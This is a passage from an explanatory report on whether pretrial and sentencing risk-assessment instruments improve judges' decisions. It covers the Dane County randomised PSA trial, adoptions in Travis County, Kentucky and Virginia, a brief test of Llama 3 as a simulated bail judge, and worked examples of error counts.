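Overrides that lower the risk level do not always help either. In a Canadian study of 3,646 people, officers made 237 overrides, 144 of which lowered the risk level. The adjusted levels ranked those 237 people less accurately than the original levels did. A study of 11,008 young people in Ohio found a decline in accuracy small enough to be due to chance. Christopher Lowenkamp, who helped build the PSA, co-wrote both of the federal studies named here, so independent researchers should repeat the work. But the federal results agree with those from the mid-Atlantic city, where different researchers used a different method.

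Some of the information that judges have and instruments lack can be added to the instruments. Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp responded to officers' complaints by testing new scales for the PTRA that include information such as a history of weapon use and concerns about a particular person's safety. The new scale for arrests for dangerous offences had an AUC of 0.74. The existing PTRA has an AUC of 0.68 for violent arrests, but the two figures are not directly comparable because violent arrests are a narrower outcome. For failure to appear, the new scale did slightly worse than the existing instrument, with an AUC of 0.68 against 0.71.

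If officers record a fact for every defendant, researchers can test whether it predicts misconduct and how much weight it deserves. They cannot do this for very rare facts, such as a defendant having just bought a one-way ticket abroad, because too few defendants share them. A judge's discretion is easiest to defend in these cases, but such cases are too rare to justify overriding the instrument for 18% of defendants, as judges did in the mid-Atlantic city.

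## The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin

Every judge in the mid-Atlantic study had the instrument's score, so the researchers could not tell how the same judges would have decided without it. In Dane County, the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School arranged a trial in which judges received the PSA in a randomly chosen half of first hearings, so their decisions with and without it could be compared.

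### How the trial worked

The trial covered cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. According to Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not influence which group a case joined, because only the employee knew the next number.

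Prosecutors and defence lawyers also received the printout, with its scores and recommendation, according to the Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019). In both halves of the trial, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or record. Judges without the printout therefore had no instrument to help them but still had plenty of private information.

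The judge then chose between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail. The trial left out people who never reached this hearing in custody, such as those who paid a standard bail amount for a misdemeanour soon after their arrest.

Greiner and colleagues report that Dane County was also shortening the wait for a first hearing, sending more text reminders and testing fewer people for drugs at the same time. If researchers had only compared the years before and after the county introduced the PSA, they could have mistaken the effects of these changes for effects of the instrument, whereas in the trial the changes affected both groups.

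### Different decisions, similar outcomes

The final results, which follow defendants for two years, appeared in January 2024. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that the printout moved judges modestly towards its recommendations. They give the example of defendants with a new-arrest score of 5:

| Decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
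|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail up to $500 | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

These decisions did not lead to better outcomes. There was a new arrest before the case ended in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% of cases without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The trial also found no significant difference in failures to appear, new violent arrests, days in jail before the case ended, or measures of racial fairness.

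In the first year, the PSA printout changed who had to pay bail more than how many people did, which helps explain how decisions could change while overall results did not. Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from that year, using only the first case for each person. Judges set cash bail in about 25% of cases without the PSA and about 26% of cases with it. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that, in the same period, judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases when they had not seen it and 76% when they had.

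In the first year, the PSA may also have affected decisions about men and women differently. Among women, judges set cash bail in 21% of cases without the PSA and 16% with it, but with only 400 women, chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

Dane County expanded its use of the PSA before the trial's results were available. From January 2020, it gave judges the PSA in all cases that staff had assessed, and also gave it to the caseworkers who supervise defendants, according to *Pretrial Services* (2023), a presentation by the policy research organisation MDRC.

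### Comparing errors that nobody can count

Similar arrest rates do not show whether judges became more accurate. Suppose a judge with the PSA starts requiring cash bail from riskier people and stops requiring it from safer ones. The judge is predicting better, but if bail has little effect on behaviour, the number of new arrests will hardly change. To test accuracy, researchers have to compare each decision with what the defendant would have done if released on a signature bond.

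In the published version of their study, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) count a signature bond followed by a new arrest as a false negative. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have had no new arrest on a signature bond. The records show only the false negatives, because of the selective labels problem.

Randomisation gets around this. Call people harmless if they would have no new arrest on a signature bond, and let *H* be their share of all defendants. Some harmless people get a signature bond, and the records show how many. Call their share *R*. The rest get cash bail and are the false positives:

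False positives = *H* − *R*

Nobody knows *H*. But chance decided which cases came with a printout, so *H* should be the same in both halves, apart from random variation. When researchers subtract one half from the other, it cancels:

(*H* − *R* with the PSA) − (*H* − *R* without the PSA) = *R* without the PSA − *R* with the PSA

Everything on the right-hand side is on record. If judges with the PSA give signature bonds to more harmless people, they must be making fewer false positives by exactly that amount. (The published article reverses a sign in this step, but its final formula is correct.)

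Example – errors with and without the PSA

Imai and colleagues' counts, converted to rates per 1,000 cases, are as follows:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 224 | 213 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 524 | 531 |
| Cash bail | 252 | 256 |

Judges with the PSA made 11 fewer false negatives. They also gave signature bonds to 7 more harmless people, so they made 7 fewer false positives. The drop in false positives is the same however many defendants are harmless. For example, they fell from 176 to 169 if 700 of every 1,000 defendants are harmless, and from 226 to 219 if 750 are.

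Overall, there were 18 fewer errors per 1,000 cases with the PSA, but the margin of error for this simple comparison is about 73 in either direction. The result is consistent with the PSA preventing about 91 errors per 1,000 cases or causing about 55.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of these data, in which 25% of people had a new arrest rather than 28%, and adjusted for defendants' characteristics. They found no significant difference in false positives, false negatives or total errors, overall or by race or sex. They also did not find that judges with the printout became better at overriding it in the right cases. The data cover only about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present their results as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final analysis.

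The cancellation also depends on the PSA affecting defendants only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. Judges could also impose other conditions, such as monitoring or drug testing, which the analysis leaves out. If the printout led judges to order closer monitoring, and this prevented some crimes, then *H* would differ between the halves and would no longer cancel exactly. Defendants knew they were in a study, but this doesn't affect the cancellation as long as they behaved the same whether or not their judge had a printout.

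Another possible problem is that the same judges handled cases with and without the PSA. A judge who sees its recommendations in some cases may start to reason similarly in the others, which would make decisions in the two groups more alike. Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed that this did not happen, and kept only each person's first case partly to make that assumption more plausible.

### The PSA without a judge

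The trial had no third group in which the PSA's recommendation was final. Researchers can still calculate what it would have been in every case. For cases in which judges had no printout, the comparison looks like this, again per 1,000:

| | Recommendation: signature bond | Recommendation: cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose a signature bond | 541 | 207 |
| Judge chose cash bail | 94 | 158 |

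When the judge and the recommendation agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the comparison depends on the 301 cases in which they disagreed. The records show who had a new arrest among the 207 people whom the judge treated more leniently than recommended, but not among the 94 whom the judge treated more strictly.

The cancellation argument cannot be used to evaluate the PSA on its own, because no group of defendants received decisions based on the PSA alone. The researchers can only calculate the best and worst cases for how it would have performed.

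Example – the best and worst cases for the PSA

Suppose 40% of the 207 people had a new arrest. Setting cash bail for all 207 would then remove 83 false negatives and add 124 false positives.

If the other 94 people were all harmless, giving them signature bonds would remove 94 false positives. The PSA would then produce 30 more false positives than the judge but 83 fewer false negatives, or 53 fewer errors in total.

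If all 94 would have had a new arrest, the PSA would make 124 more false positives and 11 more false negatives, or 135 more errors in total.

In this example the PSA makes more false positives whatever the 94 people would have done, but it could make either more or fewer errors overall. The researchers narrow the range by also using the other half of the trial, where judges gave signature bonds to people like some of those whose outcomes are missing here.

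In the real results, too, the PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than judges did, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. For non-white defendants, it would also have made significantly more total errors in predicting new arrests. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the PSA alone is less accurate than a judge.

That conclusion needs qualifying because the system recommended cash bail much more often than unaided judges set it, in about 36% of cases compared with about 25%. That is 113 more people in every 1,000. Even if half of them would have had a new arrest, nearly twice the average rate, the other half would add 56 or 57 false positives. A system that ranked defendants as well as the judges do could still produce this result by recommending cash bail at a lower level of risk.

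Dane County's framework, not the PSA's scores, set the cut-off for cash bail. A fairer test of prediction would compare judges and the PSA with cash bail set for the same share of people under each. Angelova and colleagues took this approach when they compared judges with an instrument at equal release rates. Because the published comparison uses the framework's cut-off, it is better evidence against letting the framework decide than against the scores' ability to rank people by risk.

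### How much each error should count

The comparison also depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues repeated it with different weights. A weight of 2, for example, means that one needless requirement of cash bail is as bad as two signature bonds followed by misconduct. They looked for the weights at which the data clearly favour unaided judges over the PSA alone:

| Outcome predicted | Judges clearly better when a false positive has a weight of |
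|---|---|
| Failure to appear | 1.63 or more |
| New arrest | 1.78 or more |
| New violent arrest | 0.35 or more |

Below these weights, the data do not show which is better. So for new arrests, there is no clear answer if the two errors are considered equally bad, although the researchers generally conclude that the PSA is less accurate. The results were also unclear for white defendants and for women when the outcome was a new arrest or a failure to appear.

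Judges have the clearest advantage on violence because only about 5% of defendants had a new violent arrest. Nearly everyone required to pay cash bail is therefore a false positive, and the harsher rule produces many more of them. But a weight of 0.35 makes a violent crime a little less than three times as bad as needless cash bail. Many people would consider violent crime much worse than that, and for them this result is unclear too.

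The data did not clearly favour the PSA alone at any weight from 0.01 to 100 on false positives relative to false negatives. This is limited evidence against the PSA. A harsh rule should look best when false positives count for almost nothing. At such weights, however, the comparison depends on false negatives, and the PSA's false negatives include an unknown number of the people to whom judges gave cash bail.

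The researchers also concluded that judges should see the PSA only in cases with a violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two scales. Showing it only in those cases would have reduced the error rate by one percentage point compared with never showing it. The gain is small, but the result fits Rambachan's finding in New York that judges make their clearest mistakes with defendants at the extremes of risk.

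### A language model in the judge's place

Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the same test on Llama 3, an openly available language model from Meta. They told it to act as a Dane County judge and gave it the facts about each defendant that go into the PSA. They asked it to choose between release and cash bail and to explain its choice, but no court used its answers.

The model produced substantially more false positives than the judges, overall and in every group by race and sex. Its false negatives generally did not differ significantly from theirs. Like the PSA's framework, it was harsher than the judges, so part of its poor result may come from its threshold for choosing the harsher decision.

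The instructions probably contributed to this. They told the model to require cash bail if the risk of misconduct was "too high" and to release the person if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was too high. They did not define "too high" or tell the model how often local judges required bail. If the researchers had asked for a probability instead of a decision, they could have separated how the model ranked defendants by risk from how readily it required bail.

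The model also had less information than the judges, who could read the police account and listen to the lawyers. It is now old, and a newer model might do better, particularly with the full case file. The experiment shows that this model, with these instructions, was a poor substitute for a judge, but we can infer little from it about how well language models in general could predict misconduct.

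### Why the instrument made no difference

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of effect, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA did not distinguish well between higher-risk and lower-risk defendants in Dane County. Among defendants who spent at least a day out of jail before their cases ended, those with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. The pattern was similar for new arrests and new violent arrests. A judge who follows a score like this will often move cash bail from one person to another whose real risk is about the same.

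The other explanation is that bail itself had little effect. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of people would get into trouble if released on a signature bond but not if required to post, for example, a small cash bail. The other 95% would get into trouble under both decisions or under neither.

Example – how much could better bail decisions achieve?

Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, the PSA led judges to require cash bail from about 130 more people in every 1,000. If bail prevented a bad outcome for 5% of those 130, that would be six or seven people, or less than 1% of the whole group. The trial would have had difficulty detecting an effect that small.

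If the 5% estimate is right, even a very accurate instrument could hardly have reduced misconduct by changing bail decisions. The similar arrest rates in the two halves would then be almost no evidence of how well the PSA predicts. The comparison of errors avoids this problem because it is based on what people would do on a signature bond, whether or not cash bail would have stopped them.

The estimate of how people respond to bail is less secure than the trial's main results because it requires further assumptions. The trial assigned printouts at random, but judges decided who had to pay bail, and they relied on facts that the researchers could not see.

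Imai and colleagues' first-year counts are at least consistent with it. In the half without the PSA, 30% of people with a signature bond and 30% of those with cash bail of up to $1,000 were arrested again. Their rates of failure to appear were also close, at 31% and 32%. Only 13% of people with higher bail were arrested again, but many of them may have been in jail.

If small amounts of bail change few people's behaviour, these figures also suggest that the people from whom unaided judges required small bail were about as risky as those they released without payment. Only 132 people in this half had small cash bail, so the true rates could differ by several percentage points. Still, there is no sign here that judges chose the riskier people for small bail. The judges may have done better than the PSA on false positives more because they were lenient than because they predicted better.

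If the scores poorly distinguish high-risk from low-risk people, a better instrument might help. If bail rarely changes behaviour, a better instrument would mainly help by identifying people who could safely be released without it, and a court that wants fewer missed hearings would have to try something else, such as reminders.

### Trials in other counties

The lab began similar trials in two Iowa counties in 2018, Polk in January and Linn in July. It planned to assign cases for two years and follow them for another two. Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds, GOP killed way to reduce racial, economic disparities in Iowa courts* recounts that state legislators added a ban on the PSA to a budget bill. Governor Kim Reynolds vetoed the ban but ordered state agencies to stop taking part in the trials after 31 December 2018. Iowa Public Radio (2018) reported that the researchers would therefore not get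 the four years of data they needed.

At the Arnold Foundation's request, Griffin, Greiner and colleagues (2018) reported early figures in *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment*, but warned that they were not credible evidence of the PSA's effects. In Polk County, 20.5% of cases with the PSA had a new arrest, compared with 17.9% of those without it. Defendants in cases with the PSA spent 2.2 fewer days in jail on average. In Linn County both differences were in the opposite direction, and chance could explain them.

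The Polk County figures are only weak evidence that the PSA got people out of jail sooner and gave them more time to be arrested again. Griffin and colleagues could analyse only cases that had already ended, which probably involved less serious charges and shorter criminal records than most. The PSA might also have affected how quickly cases ended, which would make the two groups of finished cases differ even though the original groups were comparable. The researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the greater risk of finding an effect by chance, and they worked so quickly that they had to correct their first report within three weeks.

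The figures on judges' behaviour are somewhat more useful, because they suggest that judges elsewhere may not respond to the PSA as Dane County's did. Judges who saw the PSA's recommendation made the same decision in 58% of cases in Polk County and 83% in Linn County. In Scott County, another part of Iowa's pilot, they followed it only 35% of the time in the first few months, according to Bleeding Heartland. Some of this agreement would have occurred without the PSA, as it did in Dane County, and some of the difference between counties may reflect how many options the judges had.

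Danser and colleagues said in 2024 that they were checking whether their two explanations also held in the lab's other trials and would report the combined results. The Dane County trial appears to be the only one with final results so far.

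## What changed when other courts adopted instruments

Most courts that adopt an instrument give it to every judge at once, without a randomised trial like Dane County's, so researchers have to find a comparison group afterwards, such as people arrested a little earlier or people whose cases the instrument did not cover. These comparisons are weaker than a trial, but they include whole counties and states, and some cover several years, long enough to see whether judges keep using a score.

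### Travis County, Texas

Travis County, which includes Austin, scored nobody before 14 January 2013, apart from a small pilot. From that day, it scored more than three-quarters of the people booked into jail. It used the pretrial part of the Ohio Risk Assessment System, which covers age, missed court dates, earlier jail terms, employment, housing and drug use. Officers rated each person as low, moderate or high risk and often recommended release or detention, but the judge could disregard this advice.

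*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compared people booked just before that date with people booked just after it. The county had not announced the date, so the two groups should have been alike. The new policy increased release on a non-financial bond, which requires no payment, by 6.5% and reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%.

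These are relative changes. Figures in a 2018 working paper with the same title imply that about 64% of defendants would otherwise have received a non-financial bond and about 35% would have stayed in jail for more than two days. So for every 1,000 defendants, about 40 more received a non-financial bond and about 30 fewer stayed in jail that long.

Neither effect lasted beyond two months. The county's pretrial office told Sloan and colleagues that judges and staff had received training around the time of the change, so early enthusiasm may have worn off. The evidence on how long the effects lasted is weaker than the evidence on the first few weeks, because other things can change over several months.

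Judges' stated support for instruments may not reliably predict whether they will keep using one. In a later survey of Texas judges, 55% said the lack of validated instruments was a barrier to informed release decisions.

The estimated effects were two to three times as large for poor defendants as for others, though chance could explain the difference. Violent crime by people awaiting trial did not increase. Non-violent crime may have risen by about one percentage point, but most of the estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance.

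These results do not show that judges became better at predicting. Judges might just have become more lenient for a while, and releasing 30 more people in every 1,000 would probably add few violent arrests, no matter which 30 they chose.

### Kentucky's recommendation

Kentucky had its own instrument before it adopted the PSA. An official added up points for the defendant's record, current charge and circumstances, such as whether they had a verified address. The official then called a judge, who could ask whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk.

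In June 2011 a state law required judges to consider the risk level and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Stevenson's 2018 study compared Kentucky before and after this change and found that much of the early gain in releases later disappeared. Sloan and colleagues report that she also found increases in missed court dates and pretrial crime. But the law made many other changes, such as requiring police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, so her comparison measures the effect of the whole law.

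Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, isolated the effect of the recommendation. The study covers about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring rules stayed the same, and excludes charges affected by the new policy on citations. Before the law, judges released 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards, that rate rose by about 15 percentage points. The rate for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, did not rise similarly.

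Better information could explain some of this rise, because not every judge had asked for the risk level before the law required it. Albright therefore compared people who scored just below and just above the 14-point cut-off for high risk.

Example – separating the recommendation from the risk level

Defendants with 13 points were labeled "moderate" risk and those with 14 were labeled "high" risk, although their predicted risks were nearly the same. Before the law took effect, defendants with 13 points were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. The difference in labels probably explains part of this gap, and part may reflect felony convictions, which were more common among people with 14 points.

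After the law, the gap grew by 6.2 percentage points to 12.7, because the defendant with 13 points now also had a recommendation for release. People with 14 points had a release rate of 16%, so the increase is about 40% of that rate.

Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases, so some of the increase came from judges who were now seeing it for the first time. If the risk level explained the entire original gap, its full effect would be 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 8.1 points. The 20% of cases in which judges had not already used it would account for a fifth of that effect, or 1.6 points. That would leave 4.6 points for the recommendation, or just under 30% of the 16% rate. The resulting range is close to Albright's own estimate of 30 to 40%.

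Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had none of the instrument's risk factors. A low-risk rating gives a judge almost no new information about these people, yet their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

One explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. People can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone needlessly. A judge who followed a recommendation to release someone can say that the legislature shares responsibility.

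Example – a recommendation that changes a decision without changing a prediction

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of causing trouble if released without money bail, and gives the blame for this a weight of 10. The expected weight of the blame is 0.2 × 10 = 2. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge gives a weight of 3, so its expected weight is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The judge sets money bail because 1.5 is less than 2.

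The legislature then recommends release, which halves the blame. The expected blame from release falls to 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge still thinks the risk is 20%.

Albright's results are consistent with this explanation, but also with others. Judges may have felt they ought to respect a statute, or may have wanted to avoid giving a reason for departing from it. All of these explanations could be true even if judges did not get better at prediction.

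The cut-off was also a policy choice. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had released only 32% of all defendants without money bail. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4. Kentucky's higher release rate is therefore mostly evidence of the effect of asking judges to be more lenient.

In an earlier version of the study, Albright (2023) found that the recommendation widened the gap between how often Black and white defendants with identical scores received lenient bail, because some judges followed it more closely than others.

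### New Jersey, Mecklenburg County and New York City

New Jersey introduced the PSA statewide in 2017 under a law that also nearly ended money bail, expanded pretrial supervision and set deadlines for bringing cases to trial. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, also adopted the PSA with other changes to its pretrial practice. Evaluations of these reforms can estimate the effect of each package, but not of the PSA alone.

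Suppose a state jails 300 of every 1,000 defendants before such a reform and 200 afterwards. The end of money bail could explain the entire fall, even if no judge looked at a score. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a group that had one change without the other, like the high-risk defendants in Kentucky who had a score but no recommendation.

New York City replaced its old checklist around the time the state rewrote its bail law. The city's Criminal Justice Agency calculates the new eight-factor release assessment for most of the defendants it interviews. By May 2025, courts had used it for more than five years, according to *How well does CJA's pretrial release assessment work?* (Kitzmiller and Gewirtz, 2025).

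The Data Collaborative for Justice, a research centre at John Jay College, reported in 2025 that judges often do not follow the assessment's recommendations. As in Dane County, researchers cannot tell whether this means the assessment has little influence without also knowing how often judges would have made the recommended decision anyway.

### Virginia's sentencing instrument

Virginia adopted a sentencing instrument to save prison space. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. *Assessing Risk*, an article on sentencing, describes fears that the cost would cause a fiscal "collapse" of the prison system. Legislators therefore set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and asked a new sentencing commission to design an instrument to select them.

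*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) is the main study of what changed after other courts adopted instruments. Their 2019 working paper has more detail on how the system worked, and their 2023 online appendix has updated estimates.

The commission built the instrument from the records of 1,500 people and introduced it statewide in July 2002. It predicted whether someone would be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. Its factors covered the offence, criminal record, age, gender, employment and marital status. Courts used it for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences if they had no violent convictions and the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison.

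If someone scored below a cut-off, the front page of their sentencing forms had a ticked box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative was usually probation, or a short jail term for people who would otherwise go to prison. The judge could find the score on a later page, but the forms gave no probability of reoffending.

### How Virginia's judges used it

Judges diverted only 44% of the people whom the instrument recommended for diversion, and 16% of those it did not. Court staff never scored about 30% of the people who appeared to be eligible, though gaps in the data explain part of this figure. The sentencing commission told the researchers that staff were less likely to score someone when a plea deal had already set the sentence.

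One judge said of risk assessment, "I also don't go to psychics." In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of judges said they always or almost always considered the risk assessment result.

Still, the recommendation did affect sentences. People just above the cut-off, who had no recommendation for diversion, received sentences about 1.75 months longer than otherwise very similar people just below it. The average sentence in this comparison was 10.7 months.

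To estimate the overall effect, the researchers compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones over the two years before and the two years after July 2002. Any statewide trend affecting both groups equally would cancel out. The figures below are changes for eligible defendants relative to the others:

| Outcome | Estimated change | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to jail or prison | 1.0 percentage point more | Yes |
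| Sentence length | About 4% longer | Yes |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | 0.8 percentage points more | Yes |
| New felony conviction within three years of release | 1.6 percentage points more | Unlikely |

The instrument therefore failed in its purpose of reducing incarceration. The working paper suggests this was because judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores but longer ones to people with high scores, for whom the instrument recommended nothing. Judges seem to have taken the lack of a recommendation as advice to be harsher.

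Reoffending did not appear to fall either. The estimate that counts convictions from the date of release suggests a rise, but the corresponding estimate for new felony charges is smaller and could easily be due to chance. The estimate from the date of sentencing is precise enough that a fall of more than about 0.3 percentage points is unlikely.

Virginia introduced a separate instrument for sex offences in 2001. It could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, by 50%, 100% or 300%. Yet according to the working paper, people convicted of rape became five percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Sentences rose for people with high scores but fell by more for people with low scores.

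Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made them more comfortable being lenient, because they could point to the score if the person offended again. Albright's explanation for Kentucky is similar. In both cases, a judge could be more lenient without changing their view of the risk.

### Who received leniency

Stevenson and Doleac also compared people with the same risk score and recommended sentence, adjusting for differences between judges and for a second risk estimate of their own. The table converts the appendix's results to percentages:

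| Defendant | Sentence compared with otherwise similar people |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

The leniency towards young people worked against the instrument, which added 13 points to a person's score for being under 30 but only nine for five or more earlier adult prison or jail terms. Judges have traditionally given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less blameworthy. A judge who gives a lighter sentence to a 20-year-old with a high score may know that the person is likely to offend again.

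For this reason, Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research overestimated how badly judges predict. They think judges may also be reluctant to jail young people at bail hearings, where risk is supposed to be the only legal consideration. Their argument is a reasonable objection to the simulation in which Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm outperformed New York's judges, but a weaker one to Rambachan's test, which compares defendants of similar age.

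Statewide, the instrument did not measurably change the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences. But in the half of courts where judges responded most to the cut-off, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges also treated them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

### If judges had always followed it

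To see what strict obedience would have done, the researchers replaced judges' sentences with simulated ones. They tried several versions, because the recommendation did not specify an exact sentence. In the table, "low-risk" means below the cut-off, and the changes are in percentage points:

| Rule | Change in share sent to jail or prison | Change for people under 23 relative to older people |
|---|---|---|
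| Judges' actual decisions | +1 | +4 |
| No incarceration for any low-risk person | −19 | +12 |
| No incarceration for low-risk people facing jail; 12 months in jail for those facing prison | −7 | +8 |
| As in the row above, with an average sentence for everyone else | +5 | +11 |
| No incarceration for any low-risk person, with an average sentence for everyone else | −7 | +16 |

Incarceration falls in three of the four simulations. It rises in the fourth, probably because that version gives people the average sentence for their score and recommended sentence. That average is almost never zero, so nearly everyone is sent to jail or prison.

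The last column shows young people's disadvantage relative to older people. In the first simulation, both groups would have gone to jail or prison less often than before. Based on the roughly 27% of eligible defendants who were under 23, the rate would have fallen by more than 20 percentage points for older people and about 10 for younger ones.

The effect on racial gaps depended on the rule. In the first simulation, incarceration rose by 3.4 percentage points for Black defendants relative to white defendants, though this may have been due to chance. The change was smaller in the other simulations, and in two of them it slightly favoured Black defendants.

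Because of the selective labels problem, the simulations do not estimate reoffending.

### Why the effects are small or fade

The pattern is similar elsewhere. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies of places that adopted instruments, Viljoen and colleagues found small falls in incarceration and reoffending, but rated the evidence as weak.

One possible cause is that Virginia's instrument predicted poorly. Its AUC was 0.579, lower than most of those reported for the PSA's new-arrest scale. Stevenson and Doleac's research algorithm used many more facts about each person but reached only 0.591. They suggest that the people were too alike to rank easily, since all had committed nonviolent offences and none had a violent record. If so, a more sophisticated formula would have helped little.

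A score that predicts poorly limits how much judges can gain from following it. But poor prediction alone cannot explain why the effect faded in Travis County, where the instrument was presumably no less accurate in April than in January.

Another possible cause is that people ignore the score, which can happen before a case reaches the judge. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) describes personal, professional and organisational pressures that lead pretrial officers to override an instrument's recommendation. Judges may also lack a practical way to follow the recommendation. Research cited by Stevenson and Doleac suggests that Virginia's judges were more likely to divert low-risk people in counties that offered an alternative such as mental health treatment.

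In Virginia, reoffending did not fall even in the courts that used the score most, which suggests that judges' neglect of the score was not the whole problem. Judges in those courts paid more attention to the recommendation but still spared many young people with high scores.

Even where sentences changed, the changes may have been too small to matter. Sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest, according to estimates in the working paper.

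Example – how much crime could longer sentences prevent?

Suppose a Virginia court sentences 1,000 people, and the riskiest 200 would each serve a year. A 10% increase in time served would keep each of them in custody for about five more weeks.

About 12% of eligible people had a new felony conviction within three years, or roughly one person in 300 each month. Even if the riskiest 200 offended at twice that rate, keeping each of them in custody for five more weeks would prevent fewer than two convictions. Shorter sentences for the safest people would offset part of that gain.

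Judges' incentives can also keep them from following a score that they have read and believe. A recommendation of leniency can reduce a judge's fear of being blamed for releasing someone, while a recommendation of detention can increase it. Albright describes calls to remove Milwaukee's district attorney after someone released on low bail went on to kill. Critics complained that the bail did not fit the person's risk assessment.

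Judges may sometimes be justified in departing from a score, for example to show mercy to a young defendant. Other departures are mistakes, and Angelova and colleagues found that most judges' overrides made their predictions worse. A court that wants judges to follow an instrument more closely therefore needs to know why they depart from it. Training might help judges who have forgotten about the score, but it is unlikely to change the mind of a judge who thinks a 20-year-old deserves another chance.

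Albright (2025) examined an Administrative Release programme, which takes the decision away from judges by automatically releasing eligible people arrested for low-level offences. The programme raised the share released on their own recognizance by 50 percentage points, more than tripling the earlier rate. The recommendation in Kentucky's 2011 law produced a much smaller change, but Administrative Release covered only low-level cases, where release is easiest to defend.

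## What would count as an improvement

Counting errors gives the same weight to jailing a harmless person and releasing someone who commits an assault. Few people think these mistakes are equally bad, so a court could make fewer errors in total and still do more harm. A court has to decide what it wants better predictions to achieve before it can tell whether an instrument has helped.

### Gains that need no weighing

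Some results are improvements however one weighs the errors. If a court detains fewer people and misconduct does not rise, it spares some people jail without making the public less safe. If misconduct falls and the court detains no more people, the public is safer and defendants as a group are no worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues' simulated New York court could have achieved either result.

A court would have to check more than the totals before claiming such a gain. Total misconduct can stay level while missed hearings fall and assaults rise. The number of people detained can fall while those still detained are held longer.

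Most reforms don't bring such a clear gain. A court that releases more people will usually see somewhat more misconduct, and someone has to decide whether the additional releases justify the additional misconduct.

### Equal release rates and fixed cut-offs

Researchers can compare an instrument with judges at an equal release rate or at a fixed cut-off. At an equal release rate, they measure whether the instrument or the judges would have picked safer people to release. At a fixed cut-off, they count the errors that would occur if the court always followed the local framework's recommendations. The same instrument can do better than judges on one comparison and worse on the other.

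Example – one instrument, two verdicts

Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants would be arrested again if released. A judge detains 200 defendants, including 60 of those who would be rearrested. The 200 defendants with the highest scores on the instrument include 70 who would be rearrested, and the next 200 include 50. The county's framework recommends detaining all 400 of these high-scoring defendants.

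| | Detained | Detained needlessly | Released, then arrested | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 200 | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Instrument at the judge's release rate | 200 | 130 | 130 | 260 |
| Instrument at the county's cut-off | 400 | 280 | 80 | 360 |

At the judge's release rate, the instrument makes fewer errors of both kinds. At the county's cut-off, it makes 80 more errors than the judge, although its ranking of the defendants has not changed.

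A county might still prefer the last row, which has 60 fewer arrests than the judge's and 140 more needless detentions. Ben-Michael and colleagues express this choice as a formula:

Total harm = false negatives + *w* × false positives

Here *w* is the harm of a false positive relative to a false negative. In the example, the county's cut-off does less harm than the judge if *w* is below 60/140, or about 0.43. For that to hold, the county would have to consider a new arrest more than 2.3 times as bad as a needless detention. Rambachan's result for replacing New York's judges in every case also depended on the weights.

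A court needs both comparisons because they point to different remedies. If the instrument does worse than judges only at the fixed cut-off, a local committee can move the cut-off. If it also does worse at an equal release rate, the court needs to replace the instrument or stop using it.

### When detention is worth its cost

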